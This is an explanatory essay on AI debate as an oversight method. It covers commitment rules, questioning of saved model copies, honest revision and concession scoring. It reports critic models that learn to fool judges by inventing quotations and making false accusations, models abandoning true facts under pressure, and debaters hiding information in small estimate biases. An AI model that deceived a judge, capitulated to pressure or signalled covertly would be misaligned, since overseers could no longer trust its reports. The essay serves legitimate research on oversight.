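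The July team suggested two repairs. One is a large penalty for the critic if the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious. But if the same judge decides whether it is spurious, the critic may persuade that judge not to impose the penalty. The other is to have both sides write their final statements at the same time. The critic would lose the advantage of speaking last, but the proposer would still have to write before seeing the critic's condemnation. The team didn't know whether such repairs would make the rules robust or subtler tricks would keep appearing.

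Neither repair directly penalises the critic for contradicting itself. A rule that did so would have to reduce the critic's reward without changing the proposer's, because making the critic lose the debate would reward the proposer even when its solution was wrong.

### Google DeepMind's training runs

Kenton and colleagues published results the following month in which the critic also became hostile, but the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Training on the known answers reached a peak accuracy of 77.3%, and using the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without a critic.

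They cite task difficulty as a key difference. The July model could already solve most of its problems, and they think this is why its trainers handicapped it by restricting its reasoning. The debates also differed in ways that affect consistency. DeepMind's critic spoke only once, in 50 to 150 words, so it had no chance to praise a solution in one turn and condemn it in a later one.

The DeepMind rules hold Alice, who writes the solution, to her answer but not to her premises. The judge must base the verdict solely on her original solution, so she can't win by switching to a better answer later. In a version with a rebuttal, she must argue against the criticism as hard as she can, and the judge is warned that she will defend her solution even if it is wrong. Neither set of instructions mentions consistency between turns, so Alice could reinterpret one of her own steps in the rebuttal without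 breaking any rule. The results therefore can't show whether a rule against premise shifting would work.

Kenton and colleagues also tried a weakened judge, which had no private reasoning and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. Bob, the critic, then began inventing quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claiming that she had misread the question. As in July, the evidence against the critic was already in the transcript. The judge could have checked Bob's claims against the question and the solution, but Bob swayed it easily.

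Letting Alice reply made the weakened judge more reliable, even though she too resorted to capital letters and accusations. She spoke last in these debates, whereas the July proposer replied but the critic spoke afterward. No experiment has changed only the order of the turns, so it isn't clear how much of the difference the order explains.

In their summary, Kenton and colleagues accept that Bob may lie. They plan to keep only Alice's first answer when the model is in use, and they compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues the case whatever the truth. They judge his attacks by whether they improve that first answer. By this standard the July runs also partly succeeded, since the proposals improved while the judge got worse. But a critic who invents quotations is little help to someone reading a single debate to check whether an answer is right.

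Kenton and colleagues tried to reward honesty directly, using the known answers to reward Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, but Bob improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change.

It's unclear whether the critic should learn during training. In DeepMind's preliminary tests, a critic that stayed fixed during training did no better than no critic. However, the July team mentions forthcoming work suggesting that a fixed critic may do better than a trained one. If so, developers could get the benefit of criticism without training the critic to change sides.

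### What a saved copy can reveal

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a debater always has a definite meaning that a saved copy of it could reveal.

Suppose you ask a language model to choose a number between 1 and 10, keep it secret and reply only "DONE". After a few more questions you ask for the number, and it says 7. If you go back to the moment before that last question and ask again, it may say 3. The model's state depends on its weights and the text so far, which doesn't contain the number and was the same in both runs, so the model can't have already settled on 7 in one and 3 in the other. It chose the number only when it answered, whereas you would assume that a person had been thinking of it all along.

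Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later answer as evidence of an earlier choice. The same mistake is possible with explanations, because a model asked why it chose 7 can give a reason that played no part in the choice.

To test the argument, Shkolnikov gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and restored each model to the same saved state before every question. When the models had only been told to choose secretly, their answers spread across the ten options. When the text included a line stating that the secret choice was number 8, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. When Shkolnikov let a model pick an option at random and added the pick to the text, the model's later answers matched it about 99% of the time.

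In an earlier experiment, *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) played a similar game and asked the model for its secret after each turn, using a separate branch of the conversation so that the question wouldn't affect the game. When the secret was a number, GPT-4o's answer changed on about 43% of turns. They concluded that the model's internal belief was drifting. But Shkolnikov found similar drift when nothing had fixed the choice and almost none when the choice was in the text, which suggests that the model had no internal belief in the first place.

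Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove a related point in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. Suppose a model hosting the game has shown the pattern "_ a _ e", its secret word could be "game" or "lake", and the player guesses M. The host should fill in the letter if the word is "game" and reject the guess if it is "lake". A host whose only input is the public conversation gets the same text in both cases, so it has the same chance of giving each reply and can't be right in both.

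The proof assumes that the secret could be any of the remaining words. A model that always chose "lake" could answer consistently without remembering anything.

The same applies to the meaning of a phrase. Suppose the iceberg debater writes "the iceberg's displacement increases" and nothing in the text settles whether the air counts. Seven saved copies then answer "only the ice" and three answer "the ice and the air". The copies may not be reporting a meaning the debater had in mind, and their disagreement doesn't show that it was planning to switch.

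Cross-examination can still work, because under OpenAI's definition a phrase means whatever a saved copy of the debater would say it means, whether or not that meaning existed beforehand. But the argument undermines the inference that a debater is dishonest because its copies give inconsistent answers. That inference matters when the judge is instructed to rule against a debater caught misleading them.

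Interpreting a phrase in an argument also differs from choosing a secret number, where copies have no reason to prefer 7 over 3. If only one reading of the phrase makes the argument sound, honest copies have a good reason to choose that reading. If no reading does, as with the iceberg, they have less to guide them. Disagreement between copies may therefore be a useful warning about an argument, even when we can't infer the debater's intentions from it. Nobody has yet tested this on debates.

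Private reasoning complicates the method further. DeepMind's debaters think in a hidden section before each public turn, and Alice might decide there that "the iceberg" means only the ice. A copy restored from the public messages alone would lack that decision and might answer differently, even though Alice was consistent. Baldelli and colleagues note that chat systems normally discard this reasoning after each turn, and that models which keep it can hold a secret. They recommend keeping a short private record instead, because storing and rereading the full reasoning quickly takes a lot of memory and compute. The saved copy would need the full reasoning or the short record, whichever the original debater had.

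### Giving up true claims

Models can also contradict themselves under pressure. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk 16 models out of five well-established facts, including that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4. Eight were available in October 2025, and the other eight were their successors, available in February 2026.

The conversations followed a sequence of 20 challenges, none of which offered evidence against the fact. Some appealed to friendship or trust. Others led the model through a chain of concessions. The model first agreed that it had learned everything from its training data, then that it couldn't independently check its reasoning. The researchers then insisted that it apply the same doubt to arithmetic.

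Sokol and colleagues found a way to make every model they tested give up a fact it had defended. The older models typically took three to eight turns to do so. Some newer ones resisted appeals to friendship but gave in to arguments about knowledge. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek Chat were among the models that withdrew the claim that 2 + 2 = 4.

The study shows that this can happen, but not how often. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving in at a turn if it did so in any of the five runs. They also counted a model as giving in if it suspended judgement without accepting that 2 + 2 = 5, and they don't report separate rates for the two outcomes.

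In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two small models abandoned correct answers 42% and 43% of the time when a user pushed back. When they started with a wrong answer, the same kind of pushback led them to the right one only 12.5% and 14% of the time.

Carro and colleagues saw a similar imbalance when model judges discussed a debate in panels. In panels of similar judges, a minority that started out right gave up its answer more often than a minority that started out wrong, even when the initially correct minority was more confident. In more diverse panels, the pattern reversed.

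These figures count changed answers but don't show how the model arrived at them. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, distinguished correcting an error from giving in to pushback by replaying the same conversations with and without one line of pushback. In their arithmetic task, a model tracked two counters through a series of updates and said whether one of them had passed a threshold.

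Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to a challenge by redoing the calculation. Without pushback, it showed its working in 15% of replies. Under four of the six polite challenges, the share rose to between 70% and 91%, and most of those replies reached the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any working. When a user expressed a fairly confident contrary opinion, Haiku gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones. In one case it announced a recalculation, showed no working, and gave a new, incorrect number.

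A commitment record that listed only answers would look the same for both models, because each changed its answer after a challenge. The record would have to include the reasons for the change to tell them apart.

Saved copies are under less of this pressure because they haven't seen the later attacks, but a question can also pressure them. Nikeghbal and colleagues found that all seven models they tested changed their answers more often when told that the opposing argument was their own earlier work. The average increase was 7.1 percentage points. An opponent could exploit this by telling a copy of the iceberg debater, "You argued before that the air counts."

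Models can also answer yes-or-no questions inconsistently. They should say yes to exactly one of a question and its opposite, but when Huang and Zhang added a fairly confident contrary opinion to their arithmetic questions, the combined rate of "yes" answers to the two versions fell by 13.5 percentage points. Some copies might therefore deny both that "the iceberg" includes the air and that it excludes the air, just because the questioner sounded sure.

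Random sampling can also make a model give a false answer when it assigns the true one a higher probability. Shkolnikov saw this happen sometimes when asking models to count entries in an equipment log. The sampling settings ruled out the false answer in most cases, but in the rest, about one answer in five was false. At that rate, an opponent who questioned ten copies of a model would get at least one false answer about 89% of the time, and OpenAI's rules would let the opponent show the judge that answer.

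A model holds its position better when it can see its own argument. Huang and Zhang placed different earlier answers in Claude Sonnet 4.6's conversation. Pushback made the model 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to abandon a correct answer that contained every step, and 17 to 32 points more likely to abandon one that gave only the final number and the conclusion. This favours letting a copy of the model keep its earlier argument, as OpenAI's rules do, over erasing the whole debate. But the benefit of a correct derivation was no longer clear on a fresh set of problems, and under some challenges a derivation with a planted mistake also made the model less likely to abandon its wrong answer.

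## Whether binding rules penalise honest revision

Some changes models make under questioning are corrections. A rule that stops a debater from quietly shifting a premise can also penalise it for openly fixing one, and reinforcement learning would then teach it not to correct its mistakes.

### Four honest changes

Suppose the honest debater in the iceberg example argues that the tub stays exactly full. The berg again consists of 900 kilograms of ice and a 50-litre air bubble, so it displaces 900 litres of water. The debater might make any of these changes:

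- It corrects a slip. It wrote that the berg displaces 950 litres, and in the next round it changes the figure to 900.
- It clarifies a term. When the opponent asks about "the iceberg's displacement", it explains that the phrase covers the ice and the air, as it did from the start.
- It concedes a point. The opponent objects that the air in the bubble weighs something, and the debater agrees. The air weighs only about 60 grams, so the answer stands.
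- It restructures its argument. One step turns out to be hard to defend, so it replaces the step with an explanation of all the forces on the ice.

Each mechanism treats these changes differently:

| Change | Answer fixed in advance | Questions to a saved copy | Commitment record | Penalty for inconsistent probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a slip | Permits it, unless the slip is in the answer | The copy may repeat the slip | Shows the slip and the correction | Grows with the size of the correction |
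| Clarifying a term | Permits it | Helps if the copies give the same meaning | Shows the new wording, but can't confirm that it was the original meaning | None, if the judge follows the clarification |
| Conceding a point | Permits it, unless the answer depends on the point | The copy may still dispute the point | Shows the concession | Grows with the effect on the estimate |
| Restructuring an argument | Permits it, if the answer stays the same | The copy defends the old version | Shows which premises changed | The rules have no move for it |

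Fixing the answer in advance is the most lenient rule, because none of the four changes alters the answer. It becomes harsh when a debater discovers that its answer is wrong, as Alice did when she switched from Alaska to Hawaii. The 2018 game may be stricter than that example suggests. Irving and colleagues write that debaters who switch arguments admit defeat, which, taken literally, would also cover a debater who keeps its answer but changes its argument for it.

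A commitment record is fair to debaters who revise openly because it shows the old statement, the new one and their order. It helps less with clarifications, which can look the same as premise shifts.

Scoring probabilities penalises a change according to its size, whatever the reason for it. If Bob, the estimator in prover-estimator debate, means to say 80% but writes 20%, Alice, the prover, will say the number is too low, and correcting it will bring him a penalty for the full 60-point change. Alice can't rebuild her argument, because the next round is always about a sub-claim she has already given.

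### When the copy predates the correction

A saved copy of a debater is good evidence of what a sentence meant when the debater wrote it. This can help a debater who honestly clarifies a term, because copies saved before the objection will give the same meaning. But under OpenAI's rules the opponent, not the debater, questions the copies, and the opponent has no reason to show the judge an answer that supports the debater. Letting debaters question their own saved copies would solve this problem.

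Corrections are harder to protect, because a copy saved earlier does not include them. Suppose the debater writes 950 litres in the second round and corrects the figure to 900 in the third. In the fourth, the opponent can show the judge a second-round copy's answer of 950 beside the corrected figure.

The judge could find the correction by reading the third round, but Barnes and colleagues tell judges to concentrate on the final round and use earlier ones mainly for context. The honest debater would have to use part of its 250 characters to explain what happened, while the opponent's quotation needs no explanation.

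The same thing can happen after a concession, since a copy saved before the objection may still deny the conceded point. After a restructuring, the opponent can find a copy that will defend every step the debater has abandoned. One repair would be to attach later corrections to the quotation automatically, so that the judge reads "950 litres, corrected to 900 in round three". This requires a commitment record that links the two statements. The attached note should also show whether the correction came before or after the opponent's objection, because a dishonest debater would have an incentive to call its shifts corrections too.

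Questions about a debater's reasons also risk making an honest debater look inconsistent. Barnes and Christiano point out that an honest debater may have to give an argument that doesn't match how it reached its conclusion. It may have relied on an intuition that the judge doesn't share, and so had to write a longer argument without it. If a copy of the debater described the intuition while the debater presented the longer argument, the two would give different reasons for the same honest belief.

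### How often an honest debater would look inconsistent

Even a debater that never changes its mind can seem inconsistent, because its copies sometimes give stray answers. Suppose the opponent asks ten independent questions, and each answer has a 5% chance (a made-up rate) of contradicting what the debater has said. The probability of at least one contradiction is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

| Chance of a slip on each question | Debates with at least one mismatch | Debates with three or more |
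|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 1% |
| 30% | 97% | 62% |

The 5% mismatch rate might describe a careful debater, and the 30% rate one that relies on phrases with no settled meaning. A judge who considered the two equally likely, and learned only that ten questions had produced at least one mismatch, should be about 71% sure of facing the second kind. If the judge learned instead that the ten questions had produced at least three mismatches, that figure should be 98%.

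Under OpenAI's rules, the judge doesn't learn how many copies gave each answer. The questioner chooses which answer to show, so the judge sees one mismatch whether there was one or five. Requiring the questioner to report the count would take a few characters and make the evidence much stronger.

Real slips wouldn't be independent, because all the copies start from the same text and a badly worded sentence could cause several of them to slip. If the average slip rate stayed the same, fewer honest debates would contain any mismatch, but more would contain at least three.

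When the questioner can pick the most damaging answer, the judge learns little from the existence of a mismatch, so the verdict depends on whether the judge thinks it matters. Suppose one copy gives the bubble's volume as 60 litres instead of 50. This mismatch doesn't matter, because a floating berg leaves the tub full whatever the size of its bubble. But if a copy of the dishonest debater says that "displacement" leaves out the air, the argument for an overflow collapses. In both cases, the judge sees two short statements that disagree. Each debater will call its own contradictions trivial and its opponent's fatal, and the judge lacks some of the physics needed to tell which ones matter.

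### The defence from perfect play

Barnes and colleagues argue that judging only has to make complete honesty the best strategy. Their reasoning is also a reply to the charge that their judge is too harsh, because on this view an occasional unfair loss is tolerable as long as complete honesty remains the best strategy.

How many unfair losses this defence can tolerate depends on how large an advantage honesty has. Suppose an honest debater would win 90% of its debates if its copies never slipped, and the judge rules against it whenever the opponent shows a mismatch. The opponent has prepared a lie so well that its own copies never slip. With ten questions and a 5% chance of a slip on each, the honest debater wins 54% of the time. At 6%, it wins only 48%, and the prepared lie becomes the better strategy. A real liar's copies would also slip, which would restore some of honesty's advantage.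 But if one stray answer can decide a debate, a small increase in careless errors can make the defence fail.

The defence also leaves open the problem that Barnes and colleagues saw in training, where such a judge may not reward a model for becoming less dishonest. The same problem applies to corrections. If the judge rules against any debater with a false statement on its record, a debater that admits a mistake is certain to lose, while one that defends it has some chance that nobody will notice. A model early in training will often make false statements, so it could learn to defend its mistakes long before it learned to avoid them.

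Sometimes the honest response to a yes-or-no question is to reject both answers. A reader of Barnes and colleagues' report gave the example "Are viruses alive?" The reader argued that people have dealt with this question by understanding the complications and no longer insisting on a yes or a no. A debater that came to this view halfway through a debate would have to abandon its side. The reader suggested allowing debates to end in a tie, but worried that this might produce many ties that were uninformative to the judge.

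### Room to revise under the existing rules

OpenAI's debate format is more lenient than its instructions to the judge. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument, so the honest iceberg debater could accept that the air has weight and still win. If a debate ends with every objection conceded, the judge is supposed to assume that each objection was probably valid, which counts against the original wording but doesn't imply that the debater lied.

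An amended argument keeps its original steps, but sometimes a step has to be replaced. In Barnes and Christiano's 2020 example of an honest iceberg argument with one weak step, whoever wrote that step hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations would be available to support it. Accepting an objection couldn't have repaired the argument, because the objection wouldn't have contained a replacement step.

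Human debaters could return to an earlier round, but only after an unexpected answer from the opponent. This protected debaters who had misunderstood someone else's phrase, but not those who found a weak step in their own argument, even if their answer was correct. Rules that also let debaters go back to fix their own mistakes would need to limit this right, since any losing debater could ask to start again.

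### Letting models change sides

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, compared debate between fixed positions with a method that lets models change sides. They had pairs of models answer difficult multiple-choice questions independently, so each model began with an answer it had chosen itself, and they kept 620 cases in which the two disagreed and one was right.

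In the debates, both models defended their first answers for five turns. In the alternative, which the researchers call Disagreement Resolution, each turn worked like this:

1. Each model reads the other's latest argument and looks for the crux, meaning the premise or step that they really disagree about.
2. It reconsiders how confident it is, then keeps its answer or adopts the other model's.
3. It writes a new argument.
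4. The exchange stops if the two now agree. Otherwise it continues, up to five turns.

A weaker model then read the transcript and chose an answer. On average, these judges were right 62.1% of the time after Disagreement Resolution and 49.2% after debate. Judges with no help were right 19.6% of the time. Disagreement Resolution did better than debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, test and pair of models, and the improvement was statistically significant in eight of them.

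The gain looks smaller when compared with simpler methods. When each model wrote five turns of argument without seeing the other's, judges who read both were right 57.0% of the time, well above the figure for debate. Always accepting the answer of the more accurate model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly better than Disagreement Resolution.

The freedom to change sides produced bad changes as well as good ones. The proportions that Jiang and colleagues report for each type of decision imply these rates of switching:

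| Model | Switched when its answer was right | Switched when its answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o usually changed its position whether or not it had been right, so its changes were almost no evidence of which position was correct. Kimi K2 Thinking was much more selective about when it switched. Judges did 21.3 percentage points better when GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking worked together than when they debated. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was 4.3 points.

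The method also left the judge little to decide. Both pairs of models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted 605 of the 607 answers on which the models agreed. When the models agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge almost never corrected it. Stronger judges benefited more from debate. In tests with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, Disagreement Resolution scored 6.3 points higher than debate for the weakest group of judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points lower for the two stronger groups.

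This comparison can't isolate the effect of permission to switch, because the researchers also asked the models to cooperate and to search for a crux. It counts only changes of answer, so a model that kept its answer but repaired a premise would appear unchanged. Jiang and colleagues didn't train any models, and they assumed the models would generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They say a fundamentally dishonest model could undermine either method.

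Their results suggest that fixing debaters' positions can waste a model's honest revisions, but removing all restrictions would be risky in training. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge under current models and rules unless something restricts them.

### Forbidding concessions and paying for them

Some recent experiments prohibit revision altogether. Carro and colleagues forbade debaters to abandon their assigned statements or make concessions, and told them to maintain their line of argument "even if it conflicts with your prior knowledge". They gave the same instructions to the single advisers in their comparison.

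In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, the ban applied even to debaters that picked their own side. The questions were matters of opinion, and the researchers described to each model a judge whose personality conflicted with the model's earlier view. The models tended to pick the side that would suit the judge, and under the ban they then had to stick to it.

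A ban is reasonable in an experiment that needs two opposing cases for every question, because without one the debaters may agree. David Africa, commenting on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, described AI debaters as too sycophantic to argue aggressively, but warned that training them to be aggressive might give them other bad habits.

Lifting the ban wouldn't be enough to make models concede in training. Another commenter on that post, who works on AI debate, pointed out that when one model proposes an answer, another criticises it and a judge decides, conceding makes no sense unless the rules reward it. In a zero-sum game, conceding the whole debate guarantees a loss, so a debater with even a 5% chance of winning does better to keep arguing.

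The essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes scores that would make conceding worthwhile. A debater gains 1 point for a reply that convinces the judge the opponent's last statement was wrong, and the opponent loses 2 points. Conceding scores 0. Points add up over the debate, so a debater that has already lost some still gains nothing by defending a lie.

In the essay's example, someone finds $100 and asks what to do with it. One AI suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move somewhere that doesn't allow pets, and suggests taking doughnuts to work instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. The second concedes. Each debater has won one exchange and lost one, so both finish on −1. The concession itself carried no penalty, whereas a dishonest reply would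 have risked another 2 points.

The penalty has to be larger than the prize because the debate might end before anyone answers a lie. Suppose a convincing lie earns 1 point, the debate has a 10% chance of ending after each turn, and the opponent otherwise always exposes the lie. If exposure deducted 1 point, lying would gain 0.1 points on average, which is better than conceding. If it deducted 2 points, lying would lose 0.8 points on average.

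The same scores can make an honest debater concede too readily. Suppose it has a 60% chance of convincing the judge, but a 40% chance of winning the point and then losing it to a misleading reply. Its expected score is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so it should concede even though it is right. If both debaters are honest, they will concede as soon as they can, so the models will get little practice at refuting lies.

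The essay also discusses Kovařík's objection that if one side's gain no longer equals the other's loss, debaters may protect each other's scores by leaving flaws unmentioned. After a discussion in the comments, the author added a note accepting that the essay gives little argument for this kind of scoring. If a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, a human judge cannot tell honest play from dishonest play under any scoring system.

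### A small price for an open retraction

A more modest option is to let debaters retract a statement openly for a small penalty, similar to the one Barnes and Christiano impose for choosing a branch.

Suppose a debater discovers a mistake that nobody else has noticed. It has a 70% chance of winning if the mistake stays hidden and a 60% chance if it admits the mistake. If it quietly changes the statement and the opponent exposes the change, it loses. A penalty equivalent to two percentage points reduces the value of admitting the mistake to 58%, so hiding the change is the better choice only if the chance of exposure is below about 17%. With a 20-point penalty, that threshold rises to about 43%. A heavy penalty would therefore encourage the concealment that the rule is meant to prevent.

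Small penalties for withdrawing earlier claims would treat most honest revisions well. Correcting the 950-litre figure would incur one small penalty, and agreeing that air has weight would incur none unless the debater had denied it earlier. A clarification could also go unpenalised if saved copies confirmed the meaning. Restructuring an argument is harder to handle because the debater may have to withdraw several premises at once. A single penalty for replacing a whole section would be fairer than a penalty for every premise.

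A dishonest debater might routinely accept the penalty for withdrawing claims, making ten doubtful ones and withdrawing whichever the opponent attacked. Dialogue theorists' rules on retraction limit this by making speakers who withdraw a claim also give up the reasons that supported it. A debate rule would also have to remove any conclusion that rested on the withdrawn claim. The debater in the iceberg example could then say that "displacement" meant only the ice, but it could no longer use the step from displacement to the overflow.

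### Penalising only the changes that matter

A rule could also penalise a debater only for unannounced changes that affect the result. The judge could test this by putting the new version of the premise into the old argument and checking whether the conclusion still follows. Replacing 950 litres with 900 still leaves the tub full, but replacing "the displacement of the ice and air" with "the displacement of the ice" breaks the argument for an overflow. If the debaters disagree about the test, they can debate it in the next round, where the one who says the change matters has to name the step that fails.

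This would spare a debater that corrected a harmless slip without mentioning it, and one whose copies gave a few irrelevant stray answers. It wouldn't stop a debater from changing a premise through a series of steps, each too minor to count. For example, "the iceberg" might become "the berg itself", then "the frozen part", then "the ice", and the judge could accept every step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 protocol similarly tolerates small errors in a debater's estimate of how people would judge a step. The estimate can be off by about 0.17 percentage points when K, which measures how sensitive the final answer is to small errors, equals 1.

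Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse what a debater can do within such a tolerance. The debater can bias each estimate slightly and still be likely to win, while using the pattern of errors to convey information unrelated to the question. Each error reveals very little, but the total information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

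To limit this, Holland and colleagues have the cross-examiner look for errors that persist over a sliding window of rounds. Honest errors tend to cancel out. If they are typically 0.1 percentage points and equally likely to be too high or too low, the average of 100 errors is only about 0.01 points, while a constant bias of 0.1 points remains 0.1. The check gives the judge more work but doesn't add to the sampling that the debaters do in each round.

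For a premise in ordinary language, the equivalent would be to compare its latest version with the original instead of the previous round's. A commitment record that keeps every version would make this possible. The judge would still have to recognise that "the ice" and "the iceberg" no longer mean the same thing.
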